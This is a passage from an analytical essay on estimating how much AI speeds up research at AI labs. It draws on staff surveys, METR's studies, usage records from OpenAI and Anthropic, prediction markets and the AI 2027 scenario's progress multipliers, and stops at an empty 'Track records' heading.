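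The small surveys for the system cards were instead meant to find out whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In the survey on Opus 4.6, 11 of the 16 respondents thought this was unlikely even with three months of work on better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. The surveys also show that a quick answer can change a lot when someone asks the respondent what they meant.

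Anthropic then contacted the five who had given more optimistic answers. All five had either had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported a final count of zero out of 16. Almost a third of the answers therefore changed after a short conversation. Anthropic doesn't mention contacting any of the 11 pessimists, so the conversations could only lower the count. If some of those 11 had also misunderstood the question, the result was biased downward.

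For Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time, but suspected that they would have lowered these numbers too. It hasn't reported any with the 130 people in the Slack poll either, although their task, estimating a multiplier by comparison with an imaginary week without AI, was at least as hard.

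METR criticized Anthropic's use of such surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. METR considered the survey results weak evidence because there were too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

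METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted it as a negative answer when one person left a question blank. In a survey of 16 people, one answer is 6% of the total.

METR's other main objection, which matters more for speedup forecasts, was that AI could speed up research substantially before it can fully automate it. The uplift could therefore be large even if nobody surveyed believes that the model can replace a researcher. The Slack poll addressed this with a question about speed, and it had far more respondents than the earlier surveys. But they gave quick estimates, while the heavy users in November had first spent two hours testing the model.

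More specific questions may be easier to answer. In the same 18-person survey on Mythos Preview, about 13 said that the model could already manage a day-long task by itself, and about 12 said that it could do a well-defined week-long task with some guidance. Only about two said that it understood the priorities of the team and the company as well as an entry-level employee. (These counts are approximate readings of a chart.) Such answers help a forecaster using Amdahl's law estimate which parts of the work staff can hand over, which a single multiplier can't do. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, points out that full replacement is an extremely high bar.

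### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR ran a more detailed survey outside the labs. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had 12 years of programming experience on average, but only seven months with coding agents.

METR found the survey participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, while its staff and their contacts responded far more often. METR paid about 70% of the participants, $200 on average. People who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual habits or opinions, so the results don't describe technical workers in general. METR removed ten people whose answers contained too many contradictions or impossibilities, such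 as work activities that added up to far more than 100% of their time.

It asked one question about speed and three about value:

- How much longer would their current tasks have taken without AI?
- How many months would they have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of them, without AI, would their team have to hire to replace them?
- What fraction of the value would they have produced without AI?

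The median for speed was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. If Anthropic's staff have the same ratio of speed to value, their 4x estimate corresponds to between 1.9x and 2.7x in value, before any correction for exaggeration. This range includes the estimates from the square-root rule and is again above Greenblatt's 1.55x.

The value answers were less consistent with each other than METR had expected. Someone who would have produced half the value without AI should need two months to deliver one month's worth, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR had also expected higher numbers for copies than for months, since extra workers help less than extra speed, but it didn't clearly find this. People may therefore not distinguish serial from parallel labor acceleration unless someone explains the difference. The difference is large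 for a forecast of research progress, since a parallel 2x is worth only about 1.4x in serial terms under the square-root conversion.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work. Two others made claims about agents that METR found suspicious. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information about the remaining two. This suggests very high answers deserve little weight, which is another reason to prefer medians or geometric means.

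As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary for a month of access. Even employees who had become twice as productive might not offer a large share of their salary, because most of the benefit goes to their employers. METR considers this evidence weak, partly because it had to estimate salaries and some people offered more than they earned.

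It also asked for uplift in value at three dates, using the same wording. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents thus believed that their productivity with AI had grown by 54% in the past year and expected another 25% in the next.

This forecast is much lower than those in the uplift models. From March 2025 to March 2026, excess uplift grew from 0.3 to 1.0, doubling about every seven months. The respondents' forecast for 2027 implies a doubling time of about 20 months. From the same 2x starting point, Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time would give 6.3x by March 2027, and nine months, the middle of Kwa's range, would give 3.5x.

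Respondents' estimates rose by 0.7 and then by 0.5, so they may simply have expected next year's gain to be about as large as last year's. People often extend exponential trends in a straight line. But respondents know their own work, and may see parts of it that better models won't speed up. Their starting point is also uncertain. METR notes that 1.3x for March 2025 is consistent with what the developers in its first trial believed, but those developers were slower with AI. If respondents also overestimated their speedup in March 2025, their real gain since then could be larger than they think.

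### Designing a better staff survey

The most useful change for forecasting what a new model adds would be to have the same people rate the old and new models at the same time. Answers about total uplift vary widely because people have different jobs and interpret the question differently, but most of these differences affect both of a person's answers. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, 13 people rating both models give as precise a ratio as two separate groups of 130 people each, with each group rating one model. At a correlation of 0.8, it takes 26 people. The main risk is that people feel they ought to report an improvement, so the survey should make clear that "no difference" is an acceptable answer.

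METR recommends asking about value, and Greenblatt wants a precise definition that respondents understand. A lab could combine the two with questions like these:

1. "Suppose nobody at the company could use AI next month, but everyone worked faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. How many times as fast would they have to work for your team to achieve as much as it did last month?"
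2. "Suppose instead that they could use only the models they had before this one. How many times as fast would they have to work then?"
3. "Which of last month's tasks would your team have skipped without AI, and how much would you have missed them?"

The first answer is the serial labor acceleration, and the second is the incremental uplift. The third helps to show whether someone has counted a lot of low-value work. Respondents should type a number and a range, since a list of options suggests what a normal answer is. Before answering, they should work through an example, such as the invented team of ten, so the lab can see who confuses speed with value. Someone should then talk to a random selection of respondents, including those who reported little or no gain.

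Sources agree less about who should answer. METR would prioritize managers and people who study productivity within the company, because they have to judge what a whole team's work is worth. Greenblatt would ask employees who follow AI forecasting and know exactly what each notion of uplift means, which he considers more important than an unbiased sample. Anthropic has pointed out a problem with its own choices of respondents, since heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use the model can't judge it well.

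Managers may not know how long a task would have taken by hand, and some will have argued for the AI budget. People interested in forecasting may have settled views about how fast AI is improving, which could influence their estimates. A lab should therefore survey two groups and report their answers separately. A random sample of staff, weighted by role, can describe how they spend their time and what AI has changed. A smaller group of managers and well-informed researchers can then use those answers to estimate the uplift for the whole lab.

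Greenblatt would ideally have a third party run the same surveys at every AI company. METR would like to repeat its survey inside the major labs and to question the same people again over several years. In March 2027, for example, it could compare what they report then with the 2.5x they had predicted. That would show whether people's forecasts match their later impressions, though both could still be wrong.

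METR suggests asking respondents what price they would accept to give up AI for a month, then removing access for some of them, chosen at random. The chance of losing access would give people a reason to think carefully before answering. At a lab, the teams of those who lost access could also record how much less they got done and compare it with what they had predicted.

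## Records of how lab staff use AI

Labs' systems also record when a researcher starts a coding agent, merges code or launches an experiment, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory or imagination. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the totals. These records cover far more staff than a poll and run continuously, so a lab can compare the weeks before and after a new model arrives. But most of them count activity, and a forecaster also needs to know how valuable that activity was.

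### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's research organization in mid-August 2026. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. Ranked by agent use, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of agents.

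"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The gap between $600 and $7,000 suggests that a minority of heavy users account for much of the total, so the average of 3.1 may be well above what a typical researcher runs.

An agent can do a person's day of work in an hour or spend that hour on a mistake, so runtime is a poor measure of work done. Runtime would even rise if OpenAI switched to a slower model that did exactly the same work. If each agent-workday equaled a human workday, 3.1 agent-workdays would amount to 3.1 extra colleagues for each researcher. That would be a parallel labor acceleration of 4.1x, or about 2x in serial terms under the square-root conversion. The table shows how much the result changes with the amount of human work assumed per agent-workday.

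| Value of one agent-workday, in human workdays | Parallel labor acceleration | Serial labor acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 0.5 | 2.6x | 1.6x |
| 1 | 4.1x | 2.0x |
| 3 | 10.3x | 3.2x |

OpenAI gives no estimate of this value, so its runtime figure is compatible with both Greenblatt's 1.55x and much higher guesses.

OpenAI also counts experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 reached the highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The number has risen along with Codex use, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025. With more computing power, researchers can run more experiments even without help from AI.

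OpenAI sorted the output tokens of its researchers' agents using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Tokens are a poor measure of influence, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than the project's code.

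One of OpenAI's less formal observations may be more useful for estimating uplift. Researchers have been posting fewer technical support requests in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. Attendance has fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. Counts of code or experiments would not include the staff time this saves.

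### How often agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 in several of the groups. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

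OpenAI's classifier would count a task as a success with an intervention whether the intervention was a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging. Suppose a task would take six hours by hand, and a researcher spends half an hour explaining it to an agent and checking the result. If the interventions take another half hour, the researcher has worked 6x as fast. If they take three hours, the researcher has worked only 1.7x as fast.

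Anthropic has a similar measure for Claude Code, but it counts a session as a success only if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In Anthropic's example of such a task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to one debugging setting and confirm a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

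The success rate has a large effect on the speedup because failed attempts waste time. Suppose again that a task takes six hours by hand and that a person spends one hour on each attempt with an agent. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 26%, the average task takes 0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 7 = 5.4 hours, so the agent makes people only 1.1x as fast. At 76%, the average is 2.4 hours, and they are 2.5x as fast. The real improvement was probably smaller, because a session that needed corrections usually still produces some useful work.

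A forecaster could extend this trend to a successor model, but the tasks in the records also change. Staff who trust a model more give it harder work, which holds the success rate down, while staff who have learned to write clear requests push it up. In Anthropic's earlier records, building new features grew from 14% to 37% of Claude Code use over six months in 2025, and design and planning grew from 1% to 10%. Over the same period, the number of actions Claude took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20.

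### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's next-step test, described earlier, measures research judgment, which the other records mostly don't cover. Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons at moments when the researcher had gone wrong, but the models won only about 20% when the researcher had chosen well.

These two results allow a rough calculation of how good the models' judgment is overall. If a share p of all research decisions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model would win

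0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of the comparisons. It would win half of them only if p were 0.68. In other words, researchers would have to go astray in about two thirds of their decisions before the model's choices were as good as theirs. Most real decisions probably lie somewhere between the two sets, and nobody has tested a random sample.

The judging is also biased toward the model, because the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody tried the model's suggestion. Almost any alternative looks better to a judge who knows that the original choice failed. The test is more useful for comparing models, since Anthropic showed all of them the same moments. The best score rose by 13 points between November 2025 and April 2026, and most of the bias should affect both scores. Still, there is no known way to convert that gain into hours saved.

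### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a prototype that it calls the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic looked through Slack messages and other internal work records to estimate how much of its research and development AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 to AL5:

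- AL0: AI isn't involved.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without any person involved.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Mint gives Claude's starting share as less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* gives it as 1% in March.

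A forecaster can't work out how much faster the staff are from the 26% of work at AL4, because that figure doesn't include how much human time each level still takes. Suppose AL4 work takes a fifth of the time it used to, and the 10% of work below AL3 takes as long as before. If the remaining 64%, at AL3, still takes 90% of the old time, staff are 1.4x as fast. If it takes half the old time, they are 2.1x as fast. The result depends more on the time AL3 work takes than on the 26% that made the headlines.

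A scale with thresholds can also make steady progress look sudden. In a hypothetical lab, every task took 45% of its old human time in February and takes 35% in August. If raters call a task AI-led once it takes less than 40%, the AI-led share jumps from zero to 100%, even though the staff have only become 1.29x as fast. A similar effect may explain part of the rise at Anthropic, where most work had probably been close to AL4 for some time.

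Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. If that number held day and night, it amounts to 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays per day. Even if 5,000 people used the platform, each would have 18 agent-workdays per day, nearly six times OpenAI's figure. Anthropic's staff were unlikely to be getting six times as much out of AI as OpenAI's, so the two companies may be counting agents differently.

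### More code, but few extra releases

Anthropic gives two different baselines for its eightfold increase in merged code, 2024 in one passage and 2021–2025 in another. Code per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so 8x the 2021–2025 average would be a bigger increase than 8x the 2024 level.

Anthropic also attributes more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 to Claude. If engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024, the code not attributed to Claude is up to 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. That remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's system fails to trace to Claude, so its size doesn't mean engineers type more than they used to.

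Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa illustrates one reason. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work before it is useful. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output of useful code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that code doesn't always need that much other work or that much of the new code adds little. A commenter on Kwa's post reported the second possibility on their own team, which tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

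Some of the extra work is valuable but doesn't make research faster. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which customers' software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Claude took one month, it did this job 48 times faster. But nobody at Anthropic had thought the cleanup worth four years of an engineer's time before Claude could do it, and it is likely to benefit customers more than researchers.

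Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, as Amdahl's law would predict. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Automated review may therefore save some human time, but someone still has to deal with the bugs it misses.

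Studies outside the labs show that increases can be much larger for code than for finished products. He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests reached 2.09x their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% (to 2.8x), but software releases by only 30%.

These numbers give a rough check on Kwa's formula, U = M^β, which converts a multiple of code M into an uplift U. If releases stand for useful output, 2.8x the activity yielded 1.3x the output, which implies a β of about 0.25. For Anthropic's engineers, whose code multiple was 8x, a β of 0.5 gave an uplift of 2.8x. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces that uplift to 1.7x, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.75x for research engineering. With the same β, the pull requests in the study by He and colleagues would correspond to an uplift of 1.2x.

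I wouldn't put much weight on the 0.25, because the 180% is the top of a range, a release may contain more than it used to, and researchers at a lab don't produce releases in the same sense. But the figure shows that a lab's code output could grow eightfold while its staff became less than twice as productive.

### Before and after a new model

Labs can best use their records for forecasting by measuring the effects of earlier models, for example by comparing staff output before and after each model became available internally. In a simple comparison of this kind, Anthropic reported that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when it adopted Claude Code across its engineering organization. That figure is hard to interpret because engineers may have split their work into smaller pull requests, and other things at the company may have changed at the same time.

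A better comparison would count something closer to research progress and adjust for computing power. Suppose a lab with 200 researchers counts the improvements it adopts in its main training run. It adopts 50 in the quarter before the researchers get a new model. In the sixth month after, it is adopting them at a rate of 72 a quarter, or 1.44x as many. The lab still has 200 researchers, but it has 50% more computing power for experiments.

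With Greenblatt's exponents, the extra computing power alone would raise research progress by a factor of 1.5^0.45 = 1.20. Dividing 1.44 by 1.20 leaves another factor of 1.20 from faster staff, so compute accounts for half of the apparent gain. Because labor has an exponent of only 0.55, the staff's own speed must have risen by more than that, by a factor of 1.20^(1/0.55) = 1.39. This is the incremental uplift of the new model. A forecaster who ignored compute would have got 1.44^(1/0.55) = 1.94.

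The lab should repeat the calculation every month, since people take time to learn what a new model can do. In this example, the results might look like this:

| Month after internal access | Improvements adopted | Compute | Gain from compute | Gain from faster staff | Incremental uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.08x | 1.10x | 1.04x | 1.03x | 1.06x |
| Third | 1.22x | 1.25x | 1.11x | 1.10x | 1.20x |
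| Sixth | 1.44x | 1.50x | 1.20x | 1.20x | 1.39x |

A measurement in the first month would have missed most of the effect.

Uncertainty about the exponents matters little here. The sixth-month uplift is 1.42x with a labor exponent of 0.7 and a compute exponent of 0.3, and 1.31x with the two values swapped. These estimates are close because output and compute grew by similar amounts, so the staff's speed must have grown by a similar amount too, whatever the exponents. If compute had doubled while output rose by 1.44x, the same range of exponents would give uplifts from 0.67x to 1.25x.

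Progress that was already under way is harder to correct for. If the lab's output had been growing by 1% a month for reasons other than compute, perhaps because staff were still learning to use the old model, it would have risen by about 7% anyway between the middle of the earlier quarter and the sixth month. Removing that growth lowers the incremental uplift from 1.39x to 1.23x. A lab can estimate the earlier trend from its records, but only if they cover many months without a major release, and such periods have become rare.

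A comparison group that gets the model later would help, ideally because of a delay unrelated to people's work. For example, if security rules keep some teams from using a model for a few weeks, the lab can check whether their output lags and then catches up. This comparison is weaker than the randomized rollout described earlier but costs nothing extra. Comparing enthusiastic early users with everyone else doesn't work, because the enthusiasts may already have been more productive or had more suitable projects.

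Total compute can also hide a change in how a lab uses it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work with Astra, a model it had not yet released, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analyzed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Adjusting only for total compute would therefore miss that researchers had moved many of their experiments to other models. On July 20, OpenAI had also shut down a service used for training, which it then restored with tighter restrictions. A before-and-after comparison spanning that summer would mix the effect of any new model with the effect of these disruptions.

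Once a lab has measured the incremental uplift of a few models, it can relate uplift to the models' capability scores. If the model in the example scored eight points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than its predecessor, each point raised staff productivity by about 4.2%. A successor expected to score another ten points higher would bring an incremental uplift of about 1.5x. One release is too few to rely on, but a forecaster could learn more from three or four about how capability affects uplift than from any data now public.

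### METR's review of Anthropic's records

The closest outside equivalent to such an analysis is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and examined internal scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

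METR started from the rate at which Anthropic's models improve, rather than from staff activity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown at 1.9x the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. Anthropic had concluded in September that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. But METR also had data on three unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October.

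The 1.9x estimate depends a lot on method. Lorica reports that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR judges the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. As Rodriguez explains, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted.

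Greenblatt's formula can convert this into a speedup for staff. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made overall progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72x as fast. Two thirds of overall progress is algorithmic, so algorithmic progress must be 2.08x as fast, which requires a serial labor acceleration of 2.08^(1/0.55) = 3.8x. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

| Pace of model improvement, compared with before October 2025 | Overall progress with AI's share only | Serial labor acceleration needed |
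| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 2.0x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 3.8x |
| 2.9x | 2.52x | 8.7x |

These figures compare staff in late 2026 with staff a year earlier, who already had some help from AI, so the total uplift compared with working without AI would be somewhat higher. The figures also rest on the assumption that AI contributes only by making people faster. According to The Indian Express, METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. If AI already makes some contributions of this kind, the speedup required of the staff would be lower.

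Anthropic's employees gave METR higher numbers. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as without AI, about double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If 12x were the serial speedup for the whole staff, Greenblatt's formula would put overall progress at almost three times the pace without AI. That is above METR's central estimate, though the baselines differ, and the model may have been available to only some staff and for only part of the year.

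Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

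## Expert forecasts and prediction markets

Outsiders who can't see a lab's unredacted records can still use surveys and prediction markets to learn what informed people expect. Prices in a prediction market can be read roughly as probabilities. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens trades at 35 cents, traders collectively put the event's chance at about 35%. Both methods need questions that someone can later answer, and few questions about research speedups meet that condition.

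### Markets and panels on speedup

Nathan Helm-Burger replied to the February 2024 question about GPT-5 with a link to a market he had opened on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. The market was about GPT-5 combined with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work over many steps. Such a forecast should include scaffolding because researchers use models through it, but traders then have to predict both how good the model will be and what scaffolding people will have built for it.

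A later market, Manifold's *By what percentage will using AI slowdown/speedup developers*, had a clearer source for its answer. Traders bet on the result of METR's second developer trial, expressed in the same form as the 19% slowdown from the first. The market had about four traders in September 2025, about nine by December, and about 13 by April 2026. The table combines some of the answer options.

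| Change in time with AI | September 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 5% less | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Up to 5% less | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Up to 10% more | 14% | 23% | 19% |
| 10% to 20% more | 18% | 18% | 25% |
| Over 20% more | 14% | 8% | 8% |

In February 2026, METR published estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Two months later, market prices still implied a total probability of 52% of AI making the work slower.

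The market's rules probably explain some of this. It pays out only if METR's second result is directly comparable with the first. Otherwise it resolves N/A, which cancels the bets. Since METR had called its new data an unreliable signal, a trader could reasonably expect N/A and see no point in correcting the price. METR's two estimates also fall under different answers, in the first and second rows of the table. The market's creator had already added a clarification in November 2025 about separate results for different groups of developers.

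Experts have also given probabilities for a much larger speedup. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew 10x a year in those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years, or 1,000x a year. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

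A threefold acceleration of overall progress is far beyond what one new model is likely to bring. With Greenblatt's exponents and his two-thirds share for algorithms, it requires algorithmic progress to be 4x as fast and staff to be about 12x as fast. A 20% chance of that is almost no help in forecasting whether the next model will make staff 1.5x or 2x as fast. A lab could also speed up overall progress without help from AI by spending more on training, although both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power unlikely.

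The conditional forecasts are more useful. Participants also estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people at day-long tasks on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine learning problems, since many already expected that by 2027. These forecasts are consistent with the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents managed the engineering but failed at the open research questions.

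Larger panels have mostly predicted things other than uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute designed one wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to study how AI might speed up AI research. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* highlights results on a coding benchmark, junior hiring, company valuations and data centers. Faster research may affect all of these, but many other factors do too. A later wave, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covered dates for human-level AI and METR's time horizon. An exception is the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), an invitation to a public survey that covers uplift.

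### Why few questions can be resolved

A question about uplift is harder to resolve than one about a benchmark, which only requires someone to run the benchmark. Measuring uplift takes a study that compares people's work with and without AI, and METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run one that estimates the effect accurately. The alternatives are self-reports and counts of code. If a market resolved on Anthropic's staff polls, traders would do best to predict what staff will say rather than the uplift itself, and they could profit from knowing that the next poll will go to heavier users of AI.

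The pilot survey on threefold acceleration had a similar problem defining effective compute. The term refers to how much more computing power an old algorithm would need to match a new model, but no single benchmark can compare models that differ so much in ability. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore based the comparison on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Some participants still seem to have interpreted the question differently.

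Even capability questions can fail in this way. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* reports an informal poll of METR staff about the horizon at the end of 2026. Respondents put the chance that the question would end as ambiguous at about 40%. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32. Still, benchmark markets attract more people. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had about 63 traders, roughly five times as many as the market on the developer trial. Its prices imply a median doubling time of just under four months.

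### The multipliers in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, is one of the few published forecasts of the speedup itself. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of models, beginning with Agent-1, to help with its own research. The scenario's research progress multiplier is the ratio of the company's algorithmic progress to what it would achieve without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.9x at the end of 2026, and AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives the values for later stages.

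| Stage | Date in the scenario | Research progress multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250x |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 2,000x |

The group got dates like these by estimating how long each step would take human researchers alone and dividing by the multiplier. It estimated that the step from the first stage in the table to the second would take humans 19 years. The multiplier rises from 25x to 250x during this step, with a geometric mean of 79x, so the step takes a little under three months. The group's 80% interval for the human time ran from 2.3 to 380 years, which at the same average speed becomes 11 days to nearly five years.

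### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by early 2026. It estimates how fast each measure was progressing relative to the scenario, and puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Company revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up researchers, was also behind the scenario.

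Most of the shortfall in uplift came from a revised starting point. The AI Futures Project said its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it published AI 2027 before METR's first trial came out. It thought uplift had only just reached that level by the start of 2026.

Grading a forecast by pace exaggerates an error in its starting level. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.5x over a year, while actual uplift rises from 1.1x to 1.3x. Actual uplift ends the year where the scenario began, so its pace is graded as zero. But both multipliers rose by 0.2, and the actual uplift above 1x tripled while the scenario's grew by two thirds. For a forecast of what the next model will add, this growth matters more than being a year behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that pace is a less natural way to describe uplift than its other measures, though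 it maintains that reality is behind schedule.

In that August update, the overall pace was 70–90% of the scenario's. The update also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise from 65% may come from the change of method.

The scenario's 1.9x multiplier for the end of 2026 may turn out better than either grading suggested. In August, Kokotajlo estimated the present coding uplift at 2x, which Greenblatt's formula would convert to only 1.46x research progress even if the uplift applied to all of the staff's work. But METR's central estimate for Anthropic two months later implies that AI had made algorithmic progress about 2.1x as fast as a year earlier, counting only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. If METR is right, Anthropic passed the scenario's multiplier ahead of time. METR's lower estimate is that models are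 improving only 1.4x as fast. In that case, the same 80% share would make overall progress 1.32x as fast and algorithmic progress about 1.5x, well short of the scenario's 1.9x.

### Smaller speedups before full automation

In December 2025, the group replaced its timelines model. With median parameters, the date for a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat beyond the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller projected AI speedup of research before that milestone. Revised parameters, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute as an input each added about a year. The group attributes more of the change to better modeling than to new evidence about AI.

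One of their two reasons for expecting less help from AI along the way was that their old forecasting model had effectively ignored diminishing returns to research, which they hadn't realized.

The second reason was how the old model filled in the values between the present and full automation. An AI that was halfway to a superhuman coder in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, was supposed to be halfway there in the logarithm of uplift as well. Suppose uplift starts at 1.1x and will be 5x at the end. The halfway value is then √(1.1 × 5) = 2.3x. If the logarithm of *excess* uplift grows steadily instead, the halfway excess is √(0.1 × 4) = 0.63, for an uplift of only 1.6x. The start and the end are the same, but every model in between helps less. (A programming bug accounted for about half of the actual difference between the group's old and new values, and the choice of method for the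 rest.)

Two people can agree on today's uplift and on the uplift at full automation and still expect quite different speedups from the next model, because that model almost always falls somewhere between those two points.

### Track records

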